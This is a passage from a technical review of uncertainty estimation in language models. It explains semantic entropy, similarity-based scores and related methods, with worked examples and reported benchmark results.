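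Alignment tuning divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and sometimes by much more at the start of an answer, such as from 12 to 1.2. Within the Llama family, tuning mattered far more than the model's size, its generation or the complexity of the prompt. This is evidence against size as the main explanation for Qwen's steadiness. Adding information to a prompt usually narrowed the model's choices but sometimes widened them, for instance when the added information included words that the model had to avoid.

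Temperature has less effect when a model's output distribution is narrower. When Yang and colleagues moved from mild sampling settings (T = 0.6, top-p = 0.9) to looser ones (T = 1 with no tokens removed), accuracy on science and mathematics questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the aligned version. They describe aligned models as largely insensitive to these settings, but this is less true of small models. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%.

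They also found that the branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer. This finding and the higher incoherence of long reasoning in *The Hot Mess of AI* can both hold, because the branching factor is an average per token and a long answer has more tokens. A factor of 1.3 over ten tokens is equivalent to about 14 equally likely texts, while a factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens is equivalent to about 80 million. Many of those texts may reach the same conclusion, so neither number measures how much the final answers disagree.

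Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how whole answers became less varied through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open seven-billion-parameter models whose developers released intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6, and measured the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers.

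The distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the version that reasons before answering and 0.11 for the version that answers directly. In the reasoning version, nearly all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, here taken from only two other models. The direct version lost variety more gradually, with a larger share of the loss coming from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Versions trained by reinforcement learning without these two steps, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards, kept about 93% of the base model's variety.

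Karouzos and colleagues then estimated how much of the lost variety had been wrong answers by comparing the spread among all answers with the spread among correct ones. When they looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. The programming tasks are the better case for uncertainty estimation, because most of the variety lost there was wrong answers. On the instruction-following test, the model had mostly stopped giving valid alternatives, so its answers agreed more without a matching gain in accuracy.

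Variety of wording can rise while variety of meaning falls. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's measured variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A score based on comparing the words of these stories would show growing disagreement even though their content was becoming more alike.

### Variation at temperature zero

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab reports that it sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

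The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a far smaller rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after that point may then differ.

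Rounding causes variation only when the computer adds numbers in a different order. Hydari and Iqbal explain that servers process requests from many users in batches, and that batch size can change how the software groups its sums. The same request in the same batch gives the same result, but a user can't control who else is sending requests. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical.

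Servers often keep the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change an answer even when each request runs alone rather than in a batch. It also cites an earlier study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

Consistent arithmetic is slower, which gives providers a reason not to use it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own serving software, compared with 62% for the original Thinking Machines version. *LLM-42* (2026) found in one test that a single request requiring repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

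It is unclear how much this matters for uncertainty estimates, since the 80 completions may differ only in wording. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines the token probabilities and notes that the shifts may also affect results above temperature zero. At those temperatures, they would add to the randomness of sampling, and repeating an experiment with the same random seed might not reproduce its score. The scored answer can also change, even if a tester generates it at temperature zero.

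### Three definitions of difficulty

Studies of how difficulty affects variation define difficulty differently, and the choice of definition can change the result. Catak and Kuzlu used labels that people had assigned to prompts, Wu and colleagues used the model's accuracy, and Hägele and colleagues used the length of the model's reasoning.

GPQA includes human difficulty labels, so two of these definitions can be compared on the same questions. Hägele and colleagues found that average reasoning length was about the same in the three hardest categories. Reasoning lengths correlated across models, so the models tended to need more reasoning on the same questions, but these were not reliably the ones people had labeled harder. Incoherence rose clearly when questions were sorted by reasoning length. Sorting by the human labels would mix questions with long and short reasoning in each group and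 could hide much of that rise.

Accuracy has a different problem, because it limits how much the answers can vary. If a question has one right answer and a model gives it in 95% of runs, two randomly chosen runs can disagree at most about 10% of the time. If the model is right in only 5% of runs, two runs could disagree just under 10% of the time, when it repeats one wrong answer, or close to 100% of the time, when its wrong answers are all different. So if "easy" means high accuracy, answers to easy questions vary little by definition. The informative comparison is among hard questions, where answers can vary a little or a lot.

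An accuracy label also applies only to the model and temperature used to measure it. A question labeled hard for Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 may be labeled impossible at 0.9, and it may be labeled easy for a stronger model.

Measuring difficulty by reasoning length requires no human judge or answer key. But length comes from the same runs whose variation it is supposed to explain, and longer reasoning involves more random draws. The comparison of long and short runs on the same question shows that length carries information beyond the question's difficulty, so a study that uses length as its only measure of difficulty can't separate the two effects.

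## Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Researchers have since built many variants and often use the original as a baseline.

### Ten answers with three meanings

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a little-known French painter was born, and no two answers use the same words:

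- Six mean Paris: "Paris", "In Paris", "Paris, France", "She was born in Paris", "The painter was born in Paris" and "Her birthplace was Paris".
- Three mean Lyon: "Lyon", "In Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon".
- One means Marseille: "Marseille".

Entropy over word strings treats every wording as a separate outcome with a share of 0.1:

−10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = ln 10 = 2.30 nats

This is the highest possible value for ten answers. It would be the same whether all ten meant Paris or named ten different cities, so it doesn't show how much the answers agree.

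Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten paraphrases of "Paris" would now score 0, while ten different cities would still score 2.30.

Using the model's own probabilities instead of counts doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

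### Sorting answers by entailment

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as meaning the same thing if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they go into different clusters.

They used DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to judge entailment. It had extra training in natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't claim anything. The sorting then works as follows:

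1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, checking entailment in both directions.
3. If both checks succeed, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
4. The program repeats this until it has placed every answer.

Ten answers make 45 possible pairs. With the birthplace answers in the order listed above, the program needs to compare only 12 of them.

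To check the classifier, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two datasets. The classifier was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. At a temperature of 1.5, its accuracy on 100 judgments was only 61%, because many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage.

### From clusters to a score

Discrete semantic entropy, the version used in the example, needs only the number of answers in each cluster. With N answers in total and n_k in cluster k,

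DSE = −sum_k (n_k / N) ln(n_k / N)

The likelihood-weighted version also uses the probability that the model gave each answer. If answer i has weight w_i, the probability of a cluster is its share of the total weight:

P(C_k) = sum_(i in C_k) w_i / sum_j w_j

SE = −sum_k P(C_k) ln P(C_k)

Suppose each Paris answer has a weight of 0.8, each Lyon answer 0.5 and the Marseille answer 0.3. The clusters then have probabilities of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.05, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.71 nats.

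The weight could simply be the probability of the whole answer, but this would favour short answers. Length normalisation uses the average log-probability per token instead. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_L,

w = exp((1/L) × sum_t ln p_t)

Every token in the five-token and twenty-token answers from the first section has a probability of 0.95. If the two answers disagree, weighting them by their full probabilities would give the short answer 68% of the total weight only because it is shorter. After length normalisation, both have a weight of 0.95, so each gets half of the total.

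Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as an assumption that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which isn't always true. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on a dataset with answers of varied length, but no difference on one where nearly all answers were a few words long.

Without dividing by the total weight, ten answers with normalised weights of 0.95 each would add up to 9.5, which can't be a probability. Farquhar and colleagues added this step in 2024. The 2023 formula instead averaged −ln P(C) over the clusters found, counting each cluster equally. For clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 formula gives 1.20 nats and the 2024 formula gives 0.33, so scores from the two papers are not on the same scale.

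McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete and weighted versions give similar results on average, although the weighted version seemed more robust when a very rare meaning happened to turn up too often in the sample. Both tend to underestimate the true entropy with only ten samples.

### The effect of one clustering mistake

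A mistake in the clustering changes the score even though the answers stay the same:

| Clustering of the ten answers | Cluster sizes | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Lyon merged with Paris | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Marseille merged with Lyon | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| One Paris answer split off | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 |
| Paris answers split in half | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.31 |
| Every answer separate | ten of 1 | 2.30 |

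Wrongly merging two clusters always lowers discrete semantic entropy, and wrongly splitting one always raises it, by the cluster's share of the answers times the entropy of the split. Splitting the Paris cluster in half adds 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42 nats, nearly half of the original score.

Grouping mistakes that raised every score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged. Mistakes that are more common for some questions, such as those with long answers or dates, could distort it.

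A more sophisticated comparison can therefore do worse than a simple one. *Anchor and Check* (2026) tested this on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of factual questions with short answers. Replacing exact text matching, done after some tidying, with a small entailment model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points for every method based on agreement, including semantic entropy. The paper attributes the drop to that particular model and doesn't present it as a general rule. Still, the result shows that short answers may include few paraphrases to merge, and that an entailment model may merge some answers that differ in meaning.

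### The first tests against correctness

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, without any source text, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which asks questions about a passage that the model can read. They drew ten answers per question and marked the scored answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. On 200 hand-checked answers from each dataset, these marks agreed with human judgment 96% of the time for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. The largest model produced these AUROCs:

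| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalised entropy over strings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of clusters | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, the ten samples formed 3.9 clusters on average when the scored answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting clusters predicted correctness nearly as well as entropy over strings on that dataset, but much less well on CoQA, where most questions produced only one or two clusters. Grouping by meaning gave a modest gain of 0.03 on TriviaQA and about 0.01 on CoQA.

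Semantic entropy worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.5. In a separate comparison, beam sampling, which concentrates on high-probability sequences, made the answers less diverse and reduced AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735.

Farquhar and colleagues found a larger advantage in 2024. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences. They were not given the source passages, because with the passages they made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 compared the scored answers with the reference answers.

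Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over strings. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the weighted one. P(True), in which the model sees its sampled answers and judges whether a proposed one is true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

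The advantage over string entropy was therefore about 0.10, compared with 0.03 or less in 2023. Sentences offer more ways to say the same thing than short phrases do, which could explain much of the difference, but the models, datasets and entailment judge had also changed. Semantic entropy's average AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. All of these models date from 2022 or 2023, so the results don't measure how well the method works on current systems. The tests also counted errors that the models made consistently, which repeated sampling can't reveal.

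### Breaking long texts into claims

A biography contains many facts, and two biographies of the same person will almost never entail each other. Generating one sentence again doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each long text into many short questions:

1. A language model breaks the text into separate factual claims.
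2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program clusters these three answers together with the original claim and calculates discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Each claim thus requires 18 new answers. With four items to cluster per question, the highest possible score is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", the researchers set that question's uncertainty to the maximum.

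They applied this to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers judged 45 of the 150 claims in these biographies false. Semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True), as measured by both AUROC and the area under the rejection curve. When a system withheld more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most uncertain, accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with P(True). The test was small. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the procedure's errors came from the generated questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

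For this task they also relaxed the matching rule, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This avoids separating some answers that differ only in detail, but it risks grouping answers that are compatible but don't mean the same thing.

### Extra details and shared topics

Strict two-way entailment separates answers that differ in detail even when they agree on what the question asked. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three answers they print, two say 1 October 1998 and one says only 1998. Splitting them raises the entropy from 0 to 0.64 nats, although the answers don't conflict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) describes two answers that both correctly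 state that mitochondria produce energy but fail two-way entailment because one is more general.

Longer answers have more room for such details. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia passages. Some of that correlation may reflect real disagreement, since questions that draw long answers may also be harder. But once every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is always ln N for N samples. With ten samples, every such question scores 2.30, so the score can't rank them.

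Comparing embeddings instead of checking entailment causes the opposite mistake, grouping answers that contradict each other. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured both problems in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact in each, for example by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859". A general-purpose sentence encoder gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1, because they shared a topic and nearly all their words.

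The language model's own internal representations had a related weakness. Hoche and colleagues compared 491 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer ending in the same four words. In one pair, the answers named Heath Ledger and Jack Nicholson before "played the role in the film". The representations of the two answers in a pair had an average similarity of 0.87.

Hoche and colleagues then paired the shortest and longest correct answers to 1,000 questions. A DeBERTa entailment model gave these pairs an average score of 0.29, although both answers in each pair gave the same fact. Pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", averaged 0.27. These figures are compatible with the 93% to 95% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues measured, because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that differed greatly in length or form.

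### Chains of matches

Clustering also requires sameness of meaning to be transitive, so if answer A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A must mean the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that clustering assumes more about how answers relate than other ways of comparing them do. Real entailment judgments can violate transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may then depend on the order of the answers, though they saw little sign of this in practice.

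Under the relaxed rule used for biographies, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but the two full dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers form one cluster, with an entropy of 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins its cluster but "3 March 1998" does not, and the entropy is 0.64.

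An alternative method links every matching pair of answers and treats all answers joined by a chain of links as one cluster. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses this method with a language model judging similarity, because the model's matches may not be transitive. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does the same with entailment judgments from GPT-4.1. The order of the answers no longer affects the clusters, and a missed match does less harm because other links can still connect the same answers.

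False matches, however, do more harm. The birthplace example has 18 pairs of one Paris answer and one Lyon answer, and a false match in any pair merges the two clusters, reducing the score from 0.90 to 0.33. If each pair had an independent 2% chance of a false match, the clusters would merge about 30% of the time. When the program compares answers only with the first member of each cluster, a single false match typically moves just one answer. If one Lyon answer moves into the Paris cluster, the cluster sizes become 7, 2 and 1, and the score is 0.80.

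### Training an encoder to compare facts

Hoche and colleagues argue that these methods are limited more by how they compare answers than by the formula they apply afterwards. To test this, they trained an encoder to recognise factual equivalence, meaning that two answers to the same question give the same fact.

They drew ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 questions from NQ-Open and had another language model mark the answers right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. For each question, they trained the encoder to make the similarity between two right answers at least 0.2 higher than that between a right and a wrong answer. Since the right and wrong answers are to the same question and often use similar words, the encoder can't separate them by topic alone. At test time, two answers go into the same cluster if their similarity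 is above 0.5.

The tests covered three text models and three models that also process images, each on three datasets. None of these models or datasets had supplied training data. With 20 samples per question, the average AUROC of likelihood-weighted semantic entropy was:

| Dataset | Entailment model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 |
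| OK-VQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| AdVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| Mean | 0.610 | 0.726 |

Discrete semantic entropy improved almost identically, from 0.612 to 0.724. Across seven scores and 18 combinations of model and dataset, the new encoder did better in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best result, 0.759, came from a score that uses the similarities without forming clusters. Comparing the answers to one question took about 0.03 seconds instead of 1.2, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of processing every pair of answers.

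About 70% of the average gain for semantic entropy comes from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, where the entailment model did very badly, with an AUROC slightly below chance on WebQuestions. The baseline was a DeBERTa model, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the encoder would do than a strong language model used as the judge.

The clustering threshold also has a large effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751, so the chosen value of 0.5 was not the best. After training, the pairs with one changed fact still had an average similarity of 0.45. Some of them probably exceeded 0.5 and ended up in the same cluster, which would explain why a stricter threshold helps.

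It's less clear how well the encoder groups wrong answers with the same meaning, because training never used such pairs as examples of equivalence. Hoche and colleagues show that it gives a similarity of 0.98 to two ways of saying that Madrid is the capital of France, but a single pair is weak evidence that it groups such answers reliably.

### Clustering by distance

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, kept a general-purpose encoder and changed how the clusters form. Their program embeds each answer together with its question and tries different numbers of clusters. Each cluster centres on an actual answer, which a user can read as an example of the group. The program rejects any result with a cluster that is too loose, selects for clusters that are tight and far apart, and stops adding clusters when doing so brings little improvement. It then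 calculates likelihood-weighted entropy as usual, so it needs token probabilities.

They tested four models with about seven billion parameters on the same five datasets that Farquhar and colleagues used, drawing ten samples at a temperature of 1. The method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat entailment-based semantic entropy in 16. But its average AUROC across all 20 was only about 0.005 higher than that of entailment-based semantic entropy, which is less than the reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04 on each figure. On SVAMP, a set of math problems, it did worse than semantic entropy for three of the four models.

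Tuning could account for a gain of that size. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried 450 combinations of two thresholds and chose the one with the highest AUROC. This requires answers already marked right or wrong, which ordinary semantic entropy does not. The results do support the more modest conclusion that clustering by distance can match clustering by entailment on short answers, without running an entailment model on every pair.

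The entailment baseline was also much stronger here than in Hoche and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 on TriviaQA compared with 0.58. Raveendran and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answers, while Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length. The models differed too, but the gap in AUROC fits the evidence that extra detail disrupts entailment clustering.

In the distance-based method, the program always forms at least two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten differently worded answers that all meant Paris would therefore get a score above zero, which is the mistake semantic entropy was designed to avoid.

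## Scores built from the similarity between answers

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Some pairs fit neither option, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" when the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god. An alternative is to give every pair of answers a similarity score between 0 and 1 and calculate the uncertainty from all of these scores.

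### Filling in the table

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, compared three ways of measuring similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two answers share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. The other two measures use an entailment model. One is the probability that the first answer entails the second, and the other is 1 minus the probability that it contradicts the second. The result can depend on which answer comes first, so the program averages the two directions:

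w_ij = (a_ij + a_ji) / 2

Jaccard similarity is fast to compute but can be badly wrong. "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Lyon" share four of their six distinct words and score 0.67, while "Paris" and "She was born in Paris" score only 0.2 even though they give the same answer.

### Four scores from one table

Lin and colleagues tested four scores. The simplest, the number of semantic sets, counts clusters of answers. Two answers go into the same cluster if the model assigns a higher probability to entailment than to contradiction in both directions.

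The degree of an answer is its total similarity to all m answers, including itself: d_i = sum_j w_ij. The degree score is

U_Deg = sum_i (m − d_i) / m²

This is the average dissimilarity (1 minus similarity) over all pairs, counting each answer's pairing with itself.

The eigenvalue sum is a graded version of the cluster count. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The program puts the similarities in a matrix W and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, then calculates a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian:

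L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate groups of linked answers. With intermediate similarities there is usually only one exact zero, but loosely connected groups still produce small eigenvalues. The score gives partial credit for each of these:

U_EigV = sum_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues. Each answer has one number in each of these eigenvectors, and together the numbers serve as its coordinates, v_i. The score measures how far the answers are from their average position, v̄:

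U_Ecc = sqrt(sum_i |v_i − v̄|²)

Suppose four answers form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 across pairs. Every degree is 2, so the degree score is 4 × (4 − 2)/16, or 0.5. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the eigenvalue sum is 2, which equals the number of groups. If the similarity across pairs rises to 0.5, every degree becomes 3 and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.67, 1 and 1.

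| Score | Similarity of 0 across pairs | Similarity of 0.5 across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Degree | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 2 | 1.33 |
| Eccentricity | 1 | 1 or 0 |

The cluster count can only stay at 2 or drop to 1, depending on the matching rule, while the degree score and eigenvalue sum fall partway. Eccentricity can also jump, because the program uses only eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a cutoff. Lin and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.9. In the second case, the program keeps the eigenvector that separates the pairs at a cutoff of 0.7, giving a score of 1, but drops it at 0.6, giving 0.

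The scores also differ in how they treat cluster sizes. If a model answers "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once, the eigenvalue sum is 2, the same as for an even split. The degree score is 0.18 for the nine-to-one split and 0.5 for the even split.

### Scoring a question or a single answer

Degree and eccentricity can also score individual answers. In the degree version, an answer's confidence is d_i/m, so each "Paris" in the nine-to-one split gets 0.9 and the lone "Lyon" gets 0.1. The other scores give all ten answers the same value.

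Lin and colleagues drew 20 answers per question and had GPT-3.5 mark them. These are some of the AUROCs, with entailment probability as the similarity:

| Score | LLaMA, TriviaQA | OPT, TriviaQA | LLaMA 2, TriviaQA | LLaMA, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
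| Eccentricity, per answer | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Degree, per answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Much of the advantage of degree and eccentricity comes from scoring each answer separately. The eigenvalue sum is a fairer comparison with semantic entropy because both give one score per question. It did clearly better than semantic entropy for LLaMA but about the same for OPT and LLaMA 2.

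Scoring each answer separately did not help LLaMA 2, probably because its 20 answers to a question were usually all right or all wrong. On TriviaQA, even a perfect ranking of individual answers would have raised LLaMA 2's area under the rejection curve only from 96.5% to 96.9%, compared with 87.0% to 91.2% for LLaMA.

The similarity measure mattered more than whether the score used degree, eccentricity or eigenvalue sum. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, the three scores had areas under the rejection curve of 40.4% to 41.1% for LLaMA with entailment, but only 34.3% to 37.3% with the contradiction measure. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating. The model's answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These don't contradict each other, so the contradiction measure treated them as similar.

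The researchers tuned settings for all these scores, such as the eigenvalue cutoff, using marked answers to 1,000 questions from each dataset. In a later comparison of 21 methods, Ou and colleagues found that degree and the eigenvalue sum performed best overall.

### Kernel language entropy

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) calculate an entropy from the similarities between answers. They object that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house".

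Their score is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. It applies the usual entropy formula to the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, scaled so that they add up to 1:

VNE = −sum_k λ_k ln λ_k

In the example of two pairs, the similarity matrix divided by 4 has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as the discrete semantic entropy of two equal clusters. If answers in different pairs have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the entropy falls to 0.56 nats. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any clustering there is a similarity matrix whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy.

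A raw table of entailment judgments can have negative eigenvalues, for which the formula doesn't work. The full method therefore has more steps:

1. An entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions. Entailment counts as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, and the sum of the two is the strength of the link between the answers.
2. The program calculates a heat kernel, K = exp(−t(D − W)). This works as if heat started at one answer and flowed along the links for a time t. Two answers are similar if much of the heat from one reaches the other, including through answers in between.
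3. It rescales the result so that every answer has the same similarity to itself and the eigenvalues add up to 1, then calculates the von Neumann entropy.

The score depends on t. Suppose four answers form two pairs, and the answers within each pair entail each other. At t = 0.5, the score is 1.06 if the pairs contradict each other and 0.67 if the model judges them neutral. At t = 5, the scores are 0.69 and 0.00. The second is zero because enough heat has crossed the weaker links between the pairs to make all four answers look the same. Nikitin and colleagues advise against such large values of t, and found that default settings did about as well as settings tuned on 100 marked questions per dataset.

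They tested 12 models on the same five datasets that Farquhar and colleagues used, with ten answers per question. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). For Falcon 40B Instruct, the figures were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.74, in the same order. The method needs no token probabilities.

### Nearest-neighbour entropy

When Nguyen and colleagues ran the heat-kernel method on six models, its average AUROC on question answering was never higher than that of discrete semantic entropy, though it did better on summaries written by one of the models, Phi-3-mini. Their own alternative, semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, skips both the clusters and the eigenvalues:

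SNNE = −(1/n) sum_i ln sum_j exp(f(a_i, a_j) / τ)

Here f is the similarity between two of the n answers, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The default similarity is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. At τ = 1, the example of two pairs scores −2.01 if answers from different pairs have a similarity of 0, and −2.17 if they have a similarity of 0.5. A higher (less negative) score means more uncertainty.

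Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.84 across the six models, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for discrete semantic entropy. The gain was largest, at 0.04, for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, whose answers averaged 4.1 and 4.9 words. It was 0.01 for Llama 2 7B, whose answers averaged 2.3 words.

The nearest-neighbour formula probably isn't responsible for the gain. As τ grows, the formula ranks questions increasingly like a plain average of the similarities. At τ = 100 the two rankings should be almost identical, yet the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.830, against 0.832 at τ = 1. A baseline described as the average word overlap among answers reached only 0.79. A difference in how the program calculated the similarities probably explains the gap.

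### Directional concentration

*Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings instead of entailment. Like the convex hull area, its score measures the spread of the embeddings, but it keeps all their dimensions and doesn't cluster them.

The program scales each embedding to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters, and averages the N resulting vectors z_i. The length of the average is

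R̄ = |sum_i z_i| / N

If all the answer vectors point the same way, R̄ is 1. The program then fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its concentration, κ, increases with R̄, and the uncertainty score is 1/κ.

This score is closely related to the degree score. The square of R̄ equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer with itself, so the degree score on the same table is 1 − R̄². Both scores fall as R̄ rises, so for a given embedding model they rank questions in the same order and have the same AUROC. Fitting the distribution changes only the scale of the score.

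The tests in effect compare cosine similarity with entailment clusters. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested three models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 300 questions from each of three text datasets. Directional concentration had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, averaging 0.66 against 0.69. On TriviaQA it was lower for all three models.

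It did better on 150 science questions with images, where the models had to explain their choice and contrast it with the wrong options. Its AUROC was 0.67 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.56 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 for semantic entropy. The evidence is weak because the test was small and the same encoder both measured the spread and decided which option each answer had chosen.

### Checking one sentence at a time

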